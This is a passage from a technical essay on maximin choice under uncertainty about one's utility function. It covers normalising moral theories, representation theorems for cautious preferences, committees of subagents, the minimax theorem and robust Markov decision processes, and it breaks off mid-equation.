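Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want a scale that gives theories with equal credence equal influence over decisions, which they call the principle of equal say. They reject equalising the gap between the best option and the mean, and also reject equalising the gap between the mean and the worst option. Suppose one theory gives nine options the value 1 and one option the value 0, and a second theory reverses these values. The gap between the best and the mean is 0.1 for the first theory and 0.9 for the second, so equalising it would make the first theory count nine times as much as the second. Equalising the gap between the mean and the worst would do the reverse.

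They favour dividing each function by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread around their mean. Their main argument is geometric. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are the utilities of the options. The functions that value all options equally have no influence on any choice, and they form a straight line. A function's distance from that line is proportional to its standard deviation, so functions with equal standard deviations are equally far from those with no influence.

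Other measures of distance lead to other scales. Taking the largest difference in any coordinate gives equal ranges, and adding up the differences gives equal average distances from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right choice. They also argue that a tiny increase in the credence of any theory should raise the decision's expected value, as measured by that theory, by the same amount. Only equal variance satisfies this. This argument gives a maximin agent little guidance, because such an agent has no credences to increase.

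Equalizing variance also doesn't set the zero point. In the career example, v1 and v2 both have a standard deviation of about 2.05. Subtracting 2 from v2 doesn't change that, but it still moves the agent's choice to 40% x2 and 60% x3. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that setting the means to zero is convenient but unnecessary for expected value. For maximin, it is one way to set the zero point, but it also affects the choice. Suppose the theory that forbids lying forbids a tenth of all options in total and treats the rest as equally good. With means at zero and equal variances, honesty scores 1/3 and the lie −3. If both utilitarian scores are near zero, Sophie lies with a probability of about 10%. That figure depends mainly on how many other acts the first theory forbids, which has little to do with the murderer.

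Means and variances also depend on how the agent counts options. If it lists x1 twice, as two nearly identical careers, and weights the four entries equally, the maximin policy changes from x3 for certain to about 25% x1 and 75% x3. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by the probability the agent gave to facing them before it learned anything about the world. The scale then stays the same when the agent learns something, but a maximin agent needs a probability distribution over options even though it has none over its own values.

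### Rescaling at every decision

An agent could rescale its candidate utility functions for each new set of options, which is much easier than surveying every option it might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical method used in this way can produce cycles, in which the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Rescaling at each decision also hides differences in stakes. A small lie may matter little under utilitarianism and a great deal under Kant's ethics, yet rescaling would give both theories the same range of utilities in that decision.

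In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a decision problem in which chance leads an agent to one of two choices. In the first, going up is worth 5 under theory T1 and 1 under T2. In the second, those values are swapped. Going down is always worth 4 under both theories. Gustafsson shows that an agent who always follows the theory in which it currently has most credence can end up going up whichever choice it faces, which has a lower expected value under each theory than always going down. He argues that variance normalisation has the same fault.

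A maximin agent might instead set the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 at each choice. Each time, one option then scores 1 under one theory and 0 under the other, and the second option scores the reverse, so the agent tosses a coin. If the two choices are equally likely under either theory, its expected value on the original scale is 3.5 under both. An agent that sets the scale once, using the options from both choices, goes down each time and has an expected value of 4 under both.

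### Converting to money

Certainty equivalents avoid the problem when every candidate values money. If the agent replaces v by w = αv + β, with α positive, the utility of the lottery and the utilities of all sure amounts change in the same way, so

$$w^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[w]\big)\;=\;v^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_p[v]\big).$$

The certainty equivalent therefore stays the same. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2022), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, give this as a reason for taking the minimum over certainty equivalents instead of utilities.

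Comparing options by their lowest expected utility and by their lowest certainty equivalent can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one candidate utility function assigns 0, 7 and 10 to $0, $50 and $100, another assigns 0, 3 and 10, and both are linear between these points. A fair coin flip between $0 and $100 has an expected utility of 5 under both functions, while a sure $50 has a utility of 7 under the first and 3 under the second. An agent that follows Maccheroni's rule, which maximizes the lowest expected utility, takes the coin flip. The flip's certainty equivalent is about $36 under the first function and $64 under the second, while the sure $50 is worth $50 under both. An agent that maximizes the lowest certainty equivalent therefore takes the $50.

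The choice of money as the unit can change the agent's decision. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe a person who is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 and must choose between a mug and $1.20. If she measures in dollars, she takes the money, since the mug might be worth only $1. If she measures in mugs, she takes the mug, since $1.20 might be worth only 0.6 of a mug. In the published version, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) acknowledge that the choice of money is "not entirely without loss". Another unit would give the same results if its exchange rate with money were certain, as with dollars and euros. Their definition also requires that, under every candidate utility function, enough money can make up for the difference between any two bundles of goods. A moral theory on which no sum makes up for breaking a promise does not meet this condition.

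### Using outcomes that all candidates value alike

If all the candidates agree on the values of two outcomes, those outcomes fix both the zero and the unit. Section 2's example of income distributions has many such outcomes. Its candidates disagree only about how much inequality matters. They all value a perfectly equal distribution at its average income, so they already share a scale.

Without such agreement, the agent has to stipulate it, and its decision depends on which outcomes it picks. In the money example, if both functions assign the same utilities to $0 and $100, the agent prefers the coin flip, as before. If they instead assign 0 to $0 and 1 to $50, the coin flip has a utility of about 0.71 under the first function and 1.67 under the second. The sure $50 has a utility of 1 under both, so the coin flip now has the lower worst case and the agent takes the sure $50.

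Moral theories can produce much larger swings. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by average wellbeing and total utilitarianism by the sum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first scale the two theories to agree about worlds with one person. In a world of eight billion people with an average wellbeing of 1, quadrupling the population while halving the average loses half a unit on the average view and gains eight billion on the total view. If the theories are instead scaled to agree about worlds with 10<sup>100</sup> people, the gain on the total view is negligible. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore follow total utilitarianism on almost every practical question under the first scale, and average utilitarianism under the second.

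Matching theories on a value they seem to share can also let one theory dominate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. It seems reasonable to scale this view and utilitarianism so that saving a life has the same value in both. With honesty at zero on that scale, any real chance of lying gets an enormous negative score under the view, so a maximin agent practically never lies. An agent that maximises expected value behaves almost the same way, even with a credence of 0.0001% in the view.

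### Do comparisons between moral theories mean anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether any of these scales could be factually correct. Gustafsson points out that moral theories typically don't include any comparison between their values and those of other theories. Giving some credence to both average and total utilitarianism doesn't commit someone to an exchange rate between them. Equating a unit of average wellbeing with a unit of total wellbeing makes the average view count for almost nothing, and he finds every other rate arbitrary and even less plausible. He doubts that there are any non-arbitrary rates, though he accepts that they wouldn't require a universal moral currency, since people exchange dollars for euros without one.

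Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, replies that some theories share enough principles to be compared precisely. He accepts that widely different theories may be incomparable but denies that this is a general argument against hedging between moral views. The income example is a simple case because its candidates disagree only about the weight of inequality. Average and total utilitarianism are harder to compare because the value they both place on wellbeing doesn't by itself determine the population size at which their units match.

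A common scale may be useful even if it doesn't describe how theories really compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a normalisation: describing the true comparison between theories, correcting that comparison so that theories with extreme stakes don't dominate, and allowing a decision between theories that have no true comparison. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), recommends equal variance for the last purpose. Critics object that fairness is owed to people and not to theories, so a theory with low stakes should count for less. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say is relevant to how they really compare.

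Maximin does not use probabilities, but it requires a position on this dispute. Someone who thinks that differences in value are comparable across theories, but levels are not, can still maximise expected value. To use maximin, they would first have to choose a zero point for each theory, because the rule depends on which theory gives a policy the lowest level of value.

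## Which preferences does the maximin rule represent?

An observer can see an agent's choices but not its utility set. A representation theorem connects the two by proving that an agent's choices meet certain conditions, called axioms, exactly when a certain formula reproduces its ranking of lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are completeness (the agent can rank any two lotteries), transitivity, continuity (a tiny change in probabilities never makes the ranking jump) and independence. The theorems for cautious agents keep the first three and weaken independence, and the way they weaken it determines the formula.

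### The lowest expected utility

Under independence, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. A maximin agent violates independence when it prefers a coin flip between x1 and x2 to either career. Maccheroni replaces independence with convexity, which requires only that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either.

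His other main axiom is that mixing each of two lotteries with a best outcome, in the same proportion, must not change their ranking. A best outcome is one that the agent ranks at least as high as every lottery. Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, restate the result that an agent satisfying these axioms ranks lotteries by their lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of utility functions.

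The second axiom restricts how the candidates are scaled. Suppose a dream job is worth 10 under v1 and 6 under v2, which makes it the best outcome. The agent ranks x3 above x2, since their worst cases are 3 and 0. If the agent mixes each half and half with the dream job, the mixture with x2 is worth 5 under v1 and 5.5 under v2, while the mixture with x3 is worth 6.5 and 4.5. The worst cases are then 5 and 4.5, so the agent ranks the mixture with x2 higher, and the axiom fails. If the dream job is worth 6 under both functions, the worst case of every such mixture is 3 plus half the original worst case, so mixing preserves the ranking. The axiom therefore holds if the best outcome has the same value under every candidate.

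Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem about unknown probabilities has a similar axiom, which allows mixing with any act whose result doesn't depend on the state of the world. Such an act is worth the same under every probability distribution in their set.

These theorems show only that an agent behaves as if it had a utility set. Andrieu and colleagues prove that a firm certain of its goals can behave this way too. Their firm maximises expected profit and must keep a measure of risk below a cap. It behaves as if its utility set contained, for each number λ ≥ 0, expected profit minus λ times the amount by which risk exceeds the cap. If a plan respects the cap, the lowest of these values is expected profit itself, at λ = 0. If a plan breaches the cap, the values fall without limit as λ grows, so the firm never picks it.

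For several common risk measures, each of these values is the expectation of a utility function if the firm chooses a threshold along with its plan. When the measure is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, a euro below the threshold counts for more than a euro above it. Andrieu and colleagues calculate the ratio of these two weights for a portfolio of French shares and a safe asset. It is 6.6 if the cap applies to the worst 5% of cases and 22 if it applies to the worst 1%, far above the median of 2.25 that Kahneman and Tversky found in people.

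### All convex preferences

Cerreia-Vioglio drops the axiom about the best outcome and keeps convexity. With finitely many outcomes, he proves that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking is convex exactly when it follows a score of the form

$$u(p)\;=\;\inf_{v}\;U\big(\mathbb{E}_p[v],\,v\big),$$

where U never falls as the expected utility rises. The function U adjusts each expected utility before the agent takes the lowest. Maccheroni's rule is the case where U leaves the expected utilities of the agent's candidates unchanged and makes all others infinite, so that they never supply the minimum. If U instead converts each candidate's expected utility into money, the result is the lowest certainty equivalent.

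The proof is geometric. Fix a lottery p. By convexity, the lotteries that the agent prefers to p form a convex set, and p lies outside it. A flat surface separates p from this set, and it corresponds to a utility function under which every lottery in the set has a higher expected utility than p. Define U(t, v) as the highest score of any lottery whose expected utility under v is at most t. Since p itself meets this condition at t = E<sub>p</sub>[v], U(E<sub>p</sub>[v], v) is at least p's score for every v. Under the separating utility function, no lottery better than p meets the condition, so U(E<sub>p</sub>[v], v) equals p's score, which is therefore its minimum over v.

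Cerreia-Vioglio traces such rankings to the doubts described in Section 1. To study doubts about future tastes, he considers menus, which are sets of lotteries from which the agent will choose later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini had dropped the assumption that a menu is only as good as its best lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio keeps that assumption and weakens independence, so a menu is worth the worst-case value of its best lottery.

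He then shows that, if a menu contains all mixtures of its options, an agent could instead calculate the menu's value by finding the best option for each possible taste and then taking the least favourable taste. For the menu of x1, x2 and their mixtures, choosing the option first gives the coin flip, with a value of 2.5. Starting from tastes also gives 2.5, because no option on the menu is worth more than that under the even blend of v1 and v2.

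### The lowest certainty equivalent

Many people violate independence in a pair of choices similar to one that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. The first choice is between A, a sure $3,000, and B, an 80% chance of $4,000. The second is between C, a 25% chance of $3,000, and D, a 20% chance of $4,000. These people choose A and D, but independence allows only the pairs A and C or B and D, because C is a 25% chance of A and D is a 25% chance of B.

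Negative certainty independence, an axiom from Dillenberger, allows this pattern but not its opposite. If p is at least as good as a sure sum x, then for every lottery q and every λ between 0 and 1,

$$\lambda p+(1-\lambda)q\;\succeq\;\lambda x+(1-\lambda)q.$$

The axiom allows a sure sum to lose appeal when it stops being certain, but not to gain any. Someone who takes B over A must therefore take D over C, while someone who takes A may choose either C or D. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider complete, transitive and continuous rankings in which more money is better. They prove that such a ranking satisfies the axiom exactly when the agent ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent over some set of increasing utility functions.

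Two functions are enough to produce the choice of A and D. One is −e<sup>−0.0002x</sup> and the other is x<sup>0.8</sup>. The certainty equivalents, in dollars, are:

| Option | Exponential function | Power function | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| C: 25% chance of $3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
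| D: 20% chance of $4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

An agent with only the exponential function would choose A and C, and one with only the power function would choose B and D. The cautious agent uses the exponential function to value B, and it chooses A because 3,000 is more than 2,904. It uses the power function to value C and D, and it chooses D because 535 is more than 530.

The proof that the axioms lead to this formula has five steps.

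1. Keep only the comparisons that survive every mixture. Write p ≽′ q if λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r for every lottery r and every λ above 0 and up to 1. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this relation the linear core.
2. The linear core satisfies independence but may be incomplete. By the multi-utility theorem from Section 2, there is a set W of utility functions such that p ≽′ q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every function in W. Because more money is better, these functions can all be increasing.
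3. Score each lottery by the sure sum that the agent finds equally good. These scores reproduce the agent's full ranking.
4. The full ranking agrees with every comparison in the linear core. By negative certainty independence, if p is at least as good as a sure x, this comparison survives every mixture, so p ≽′ x.
5. Let x be the score of p. By step 4, p ≽′ x, so every function in W values p at x or more. If the lowest of these values were above x, some sum y between the two would satisfy p ≽′ y. The agent would then rank p above x, which contradicts the choice of x. The lowest value is therefore x.

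The new axiom also implies convexity. If the agent is indifferent between p and getting x for sure, the axiom implies that replacing p with x in a mixture of p and q can't improve the mixture. If the same is true of q, then replacing q with x can't improve it either. After both replacements the agent gets x for sure, so the original mixture is at least as good as x for sure.

Maccheroni's agents can violate negative certainty independence, as an example with careers in place of sums of money shows. The maximin agent prefers a coin flip between x1 and x2 to x1 for sure. When both options are mixed half and half with x2, the coin flip becomes a 25% chance of x1 and a 75% chance of x2, with a worst case of 1.25, while the sure x1 becomes a fair coin flip between x1 and x2, with a worst case of 2.5. The agent's preference reverses because x1 hedges against x2. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note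 that Maccheroni's rule was never meant to explain the attraction of certainty, since under his rule even a sure outcome can have several values.

Rank-dependent utility, an older explanation of Allais's choices, assumes that people know their utility function but distort probabilities. Dillenberger showed that rank-dependent preferences satisfy negative certainty independence only when they reduce to ordinary expected utility. Choices can therefore distinguish distorted probabilities from doubts about utility.

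### How far choices identify the set

Even complete knowledge of an agent's choices wouldn't reveal every utility function it considers possible. Replacing the set of functions with its convex hull never changes the lowest certainty equivalent, so we can't tell from the choices whether a weighted average of functions in the set also belongs to it. We also can't detect functions that never give the lowest certainty equivalent, such as all but the most risk-averse of the power functions in Section 2.

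Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that every ranking satisfying their axioms has a smallest set of utility functions that represents it, when each function is scaled to give the lowest sum a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. This set is unique up to its closed convex hull, and the hull of any other set that produces the same choices contains it. The smallest set also represents the linear core. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) start from the same core in the proofs for their later model, in *Supplement to “Caution and Reference Effects”*.

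The linear core also suggests that the questioner in Section 2, who saw a maximin agent pick x3 over x1 and wrongly ruled out v1, should ask about mixtures. Mixing each option equally with x2 reverses the agent's preference, because half x3 and half x2 has a worst case of 1.5, while half x1 and half x2 has a worst case of 2.5. The agent chose x3 over x1 out of caution, so that choice rules out neither function. But x3 beats the coin flip between x1 and x2 even when both are mixed in the same way with any other option, because x3 is worth more under both functions.

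The smallest set also separates two reasons why agent A might be more averse to risk than agent B. A's utility functions may be more sharply curved, or A may have more of them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call A more indecisive than B if every comparison in A's linear core is also in B's. This happens exactly when the hull of A's smallest set contains the hull of B's, and A is then also more averse to risk.

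### When in doubt, take the sure thing

The same formula also describes an agent that has gaps in its preferences and fills them cautiously. For the person in Section 2, any value from $3,500 to $4,500 is plausible for a gamble with an even chance of $0 or $10,000. She is sure that the gamble beats $3,400 and that $4,600 beats the gamble, but she can't rank it against $4,000. If she takes the sure sum whenever she is in doubt, she takes the $4,000, and she would also take any other sum above $3,500. She therefore chooses as if the gamble were worth $3,500.

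A cautious completion extends incomplete preferences to a complete ranking by keeping every comparison the agent was sure of and ranking a sure sum above a lottery unless the agent was sure the lottery was at least as good. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that preferences satisfying the usual axioms apart from completeness have exactly one cautious completion, which ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent over the same set of utility functions. An observer can't tell whether an agent completed its preferences cautiously or had complete preferences from the start.

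Maccheroni's rule also fills gaps in an agent's preferences, but it doesn't always favour the certain option. In Section 3, an agent following the rule chose a coin flip for $100 over a sure $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for unknown probabilities can be derived in a similar way. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) imagine a policymaker with two rankings of acts. The first contains only preferences that she could justify to any reasonable person, so it has gaps. The second is complete and guides her choices, which others can't convince her are wrong. Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires the second ranking to include every preference in the first. Caution requires her to choose an act that has the same result in every state of the world over an uncertain act, unless she can justify preferring the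 uncertain one. Together with standard axioms on each ranking, these imply that she maximises the lowest expected utility over the set of probability distributions that represents the first ranking.

Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental and Caution as extreme. Suppose an agent has no information about which state will occur. One act gives her a utility of 1 in every state except one, where it gives slightly less than 0. Another gives her exactly 0 in every state. Because she can't rule out a distribution that makes the bad state certain, Caution requires her to choose the second act, however small the possible loss from the first. If she drops Caution but keeps the other axioms, she can apply the maximin rule to a smaller set of distributions, or choose a single distribution and maximise expected utility. Having incomplete preferences therefore doesn't require her to be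 this cautious.

### Criteria without numbers

Maximin can also arise without lotteries or mixtures. Richter and Rubinstein (2019), in *Convex preferences*, consider an agent that judges options by several criteria, each of which only ranks them. Suppose a department judges job candidates on research, teaching and charm. One argument for preferring Bea to Al is that, on each criterion, Bea beats some candidate whom the department already prefers to Al. Richter and Rubinstein call the department's preferences convex if it always accepts arguments of this form.

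With finitely many options and preferences without ties, an agent has convex preferences exactly when it can score the options on each criterion, following that criterion's ranking, so that it always prefers the option with the higher minimum score. For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cat rank first, second and third in research and in the reverse order in teaching, and the department ranks Bob first, then Ann, then Cat. It can score Ann, Bob and Cat 4, 3 and 1 for research and 2, 3 and 4 for teaching. Their minimum scores are then 2, 3 and 1, which match the department's ranking.

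When the criteria have no ties either, an agent can build a convex ranking from the bottom up by placing someone who is last on at least one criterion at the bottom, then repeating this with the remaining candidates. In the example, the department can put Ann or Cat at the bottom but not Bob, who is last in neither research nor teaching. Four of the six possible rankings are therefore convex. One of them is the research ranking, which the department can represent by raising all the teaching scores until each candidate's research score is the lower of the two. Here, the common scale sought in Section 3 comes from the agent's preferences.

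### The agent as a committee

A utility set can also describe a coalition (Section 2), and Maccheroni suggests a similar reading of a single person, in which the most pessimistic of several selves prevails. Which self is most pessimistic can change from one decision to the next. In the career example, the self with v2 determines the value of x1, and the self with v1 determines the value of x2.

This reading invites a conjecture: any committee of subagents, meaning parts of an agent with goals of their own, can be modelled as one agent with Knightian uncertainty over its utility function. Cerreia-Vioglio's theorem supports the conjecture for committees whose joint ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive, continuous and convex. Some committees that don't look pessimistic satisfy these conditions. Suppose a committee of two picks the policy with the highest product of its members' expected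 utilities, as in a standard solution to bargaining problems. Let a and b be these expected utilities, neither of them negative. Then

$$\sqrt{ab}\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\tfrac12\Big(\lambda a+\frac{b}{\lambda}\Big),$$

so the committee ranks policies exactly like a maximin agent whose utility set contains ½(λv1 + v2/λ) for every positive λ. This agent isn't unsure which member is right, because neither member's own function is in the set. It is unsure how to weigh them.

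Majority voting is a counterexample to the conjecture, because it can produce cycles. Suppose three members rank three policies as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Majorities then prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. A maximin agent gives each policy a single value, so its preferences can't cycle. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) covers committees like this one. It keeps the independence axiom but drops completeness, transitivity and continuity. The agent then acts as if it had a collection of coalitions, each made up of utility functions. It finds p at least as good as q if every coalition contains a utility function that gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

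With three members, majority rule corresponds to the three coalitions of two. If each member forms a coalition alone, the committee needs unanimity to rank a pair, so it leaves some pairs unranked. Maximin agents rank every pair and satisfy all the axioms except independence. Only expected-utility maximisers satisfy independence as well.

Other committees have complete and transitive rankings that aren't convex. If the most optimistic member always decides, x1 and x2 are worth 5 each and a coin flip between them is worth only 2.5, so the committee dislikes hedging. Richter and Rubinstein point out that the Borda rule, under which members award points by rank, can also fail to be convex. Suppose three members rank four options, from best to worst, a, c, b, d; c, d, b, a; and d, a, b, c, and each awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in that order. Then a, c and d get 5 points each and b gets 3. The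 rule ranks b last although no member does, which no convex ranking can do. The conjecture therefore fails for the maximin rule, although an agent unsure of its utility function could imitate the optimistic committee by judging each option by its best case.

Doubts about goals can also come from doubts about the world. *Single-crossing dominance* considers a person who has several possible probability distributions for her own wealth. An extra $100 may matter less to her if she is rich, so each distribution gives her a different utility function for gains, even though she has only one for total wealth. Gilboa and colleagues describe someone who can't choose between a small rental car that is easy to park and a larger one that is comfortable on long trips, partly because she doesn't know how much she will drive. In principle, one can always treat doubts about taste this way, by assuming that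 wellbeing depends on unknown facts. Gilboa and colleagues find this less natural for a diner who knows a restaurant well and still can't choose between steak and lobster.

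## What does a maximin policy look like, and how is it computed?

An agent can find its maximin policy by imagining a zero-sum game against an opponent. The agent picks a policy π, the opponent picks a function v from the utility set V, and the agent wins E<sub>π</sub>[v] while the opponent loses the same amount. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), describe a contest for welding robots with three judges, any of whom can eliminate a robot. One judge scores speed, another power consumption and the third precision. The best plan maximises the lowest of the three scores, as it would if an enemy picked a single judge after seeing the plan.

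### The minimax theorem

If the agent moves first, the opponent responds with the worst function for the agent's policy, so the agent can secure the maximin value. If the opponent moves first, the agent responds with the best policy for the function it faces. Moving second can't hurt the agent, so it does at least as well in the second case. The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order makes no difference:

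$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{v\in V}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]\;=\;\min_{v\in V}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[v].$$

The minimax theorem requires the set of policies and the utility set to be convex and compact (closed and bounded, when there are finitely many outcomes). It also requires the payoff to be linear in the policy's probabilities and in the utility function, as expected utility is. John von Neumann proved the first version in 1928.

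Lowering x3 from 3 to 2 in the career example shows why both sets must be convex. The three careers are now worth 5, 0 and 2 under v1 and 0, 5 and 2 under v2. An agent that cannot randomise can guarantee only 2, by taking x3, but would get at least 2.5 if the opponent moved first. If the agent can randomise but the opponent must pick v1 or v2 rather than a blend, the agent can guarantee 2.5 by moving first and gets 5 by moving second. Moving first and moving second give the same value, 2.5, only when both sides can mix. Section 2 showed that adding the blends never changes the agent's maximin choice, but without them the right-hand side of the theorem can exceed the left.

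A picture gives the proof for two candidates. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under v1 and v2. The policies in the example fill a triangle with corners (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2). Let m be the highest worst case that any policy achieves. No policy has both coordinates above m, so the triangle doesn't overlap the region where both coordinates exceed m. Both shapes are convex, so a straight line separates them. The region extends without limit upwards and to the right, so the line cannot slope upwards. There is therefore a weight λ between 0 and 1 such that every policy with coordinates (a, b) satisfies

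$$\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b\;\le\;m.$$

No policy is worth more than m under the blend λv1 + (1 − λ)v2, so the opponent can limit the agent to m by choosing this blend first. The two sides of the theorem are therefore equal. With more candidates, the same argument uses a plane or a higher-dimensional surface instead of the line.

### The saddle point and the least favourable utility

Call this blend v\*, and let π\* be a maximin policy. Since π\* is worth at least m under every function in V, it is worth at least m under v\*. No policy is worth more than m under v\*, so π\* is worth exactly m there. Therefore, for every policy π and every v in V,

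$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v^*]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v^*]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v].$$

Such a pair is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The function v\* is the least favourable utility, the member of V under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest.

In the example, a policy that takes x3 with probability c has a value of 2.5 − 0.5c when averaged over v1 and v2, and its worst case can't exceed that average. The most the agent can guarantee is therefore 2.5, which it achieves only by tossing a fair coin between x1 and x2. If the opponent puts weight λ on v1 and 1 − λ on v2, the careers are worth 5λ, 5(1 − λ) and 2. The opponent minimises the largest of these values by choosing λ = 1/2, so the least favourable utility is the equal average, which assigns 2.5, 2.5 and 2.

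The example's numbers come from an AI Alignment Forum post, *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI*, where x3 is worth 3. In that version, which Section 1 used, the corner (3, 3) lies beyond the line from (5, 0) to (0, 5). Many lines touch the triangle there without crossing it, so the least favourable utility isn't unique. It can be any blend under which x3 is the best option.

### Why one utility function can't replace the set

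With x3 at 2, the fair coin is an optimal policy for the equal average. But x1, x2 and every mixture of them are also worth 2.5 under that average. An agent that knew only the least favourable utility might therefore take x1 for certain, which is worth 0 under v2. McMahan and colleagues warn that in planning problems, too, a best response to the opponent's final mixture need not be the policy that protects the agent.

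Such ties arise whenever the agent has to randomise. A mixture's expected utility under v\* is the weighted average of its components' utilities, so the mixture is optimal under v\* only if every component is. The agent may therefore use only options that are optimal under v\*, the least favourable utility, and must mix them in proportions for which no other candidate utility gives the mixture a lower expected value.

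The least favourable utility also changes with the available options. Suppose the agent can also choose a fourth career, x4, worth 6 under v1 and 1 under v2. It now tosses a fair coin between x4 and x2, which is worth 3 under both functions. The least favourable utility becomes 0.4v1 + 0.6v2. Under this utility, x4 and x2 are worth 3 each, and x1 and x3 are worth 2 each.

No fixed utility function u explains both choices. An expected-utility maximiser would toss the first coin only if u(x1) = u(x2), and the second only if u(x4) = u(x2). If it tossed both, it would therefore be indifferent between x1 and x4. The maximin agent strictly prefers x4, which is better under both candidate utility functions.

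As long as the scales of the candidate utility functions stay fixed, a policy's worst case doesn't depend on which other policies are available. The agent therefore ranks any two policies the same way whatever the other options are, and removing a policy it would not have chosen never alters its choice. Removing it changes only the single utility function that would make the chosen policy optimal.

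### Would the agent keep tossing the coin?

Suppose the coin lands and selects x1. The worst case of x1 is 0, while another toss has a worst case of 2.5, so the agent seems to have a reason to toss again. The same would be true after the next toss, and an agent that tossed again every time would never start a career.

The agent's value for the coin depends on when it takes the minimum. There are two ways to calculate it:

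$$\min_{v\in V}\Big[\tfrac12 v(x_1)+\tfrac12 v(x_2)\Big]=2.5,\qquad \tfrac12\min_{v\in V}v(x_1)+\tfrac12\min_{v\in V}v(x_2)=0.$$

A maximin agent can evaluate a coin toss between options in two ways. It can average over the coin's results and then find the worst candidate utility function, or it can find the worst candidate after each result, which makes the coin useless. Experimenters who study unknown probabilities face the same issue when they toss a coin to decide which of a subject's bets counts. A subject who bets on an event in one question and against it in another then has an even chance of winning, whether or not the event occurs. *Randomize at your own Risk* explains that the argument that this removes the uncertainty assumes subjects consider the bets together and the event is resolved before the coin toss.

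The maximin rule ranks policies, so it uses the first calculation. The policy "toss once and accept the result" has a worst case of 2.5. No plan for further tosses improves on this, since any plan that ends in x1 or x2 is also a lottery between them. A plan to toss again only when the first toss selects x1 does worse, because the agent then ends up with x1 a quarter of the time and its worst case falls to 1.25.

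This reply assumes that the agent carries out its policy. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, prove that people who are averse to unknown probabilities are indifferent to randomising beforehand if their plans always agree with their later preferences. An agent that strictly prefers the coin will therefore sometimes want to abandon its plan. Section 7 discusses whether it can keep to a plan after receiving evidence.

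### Planning over many steps

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The starting state is s with probability p<sub>0</sub>(s). At each step, the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a, and the next state is s′ with a known probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action a in state s. The utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps after the start multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Each candidate utility function has its own reward function, but the probabilities are the same for all of them.

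The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the agent can't list them all. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes each policy instead by its state-action frequencies,

$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),$$

which work like Section 1's weights for how often and how soon a policy visits each state. The policy's expected utility, Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), is linear in the frequencies and in the rewards, as the minimax theorem requires. If the utility set has K extreme points, or corners, with reward functions r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>K</sub>, the agent solves the linear program

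$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{t,\;\mu\ge 0}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) && \text{for } i=1,\dots,K,\\
& \sum_a\mu(s',a)\;=\;p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a) && \text{for every state } s'.
\end{aligned}$$

The first group of constraints makes t a worst-case guarantee. The second group makes the time the agent spends in each state match its arrivals there. The agent's policy is then to take action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/Σ<sub>b</sub> μ(s, b).

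Consider a worker who each year either works in her home town or spends the year moving to the coast, where she then works for good. Under v1 each year of work at home is worth 1 and everything else 0. Under v2 only years of work on the coast count, also at 1 each. The discount factor is 0.9. Let h, m and c be the frequencies of working at home, moving, and working on the coast. The flow constraints are

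$$h+m=1+0.9h,\qquad c=0.9m+0.9c,$$

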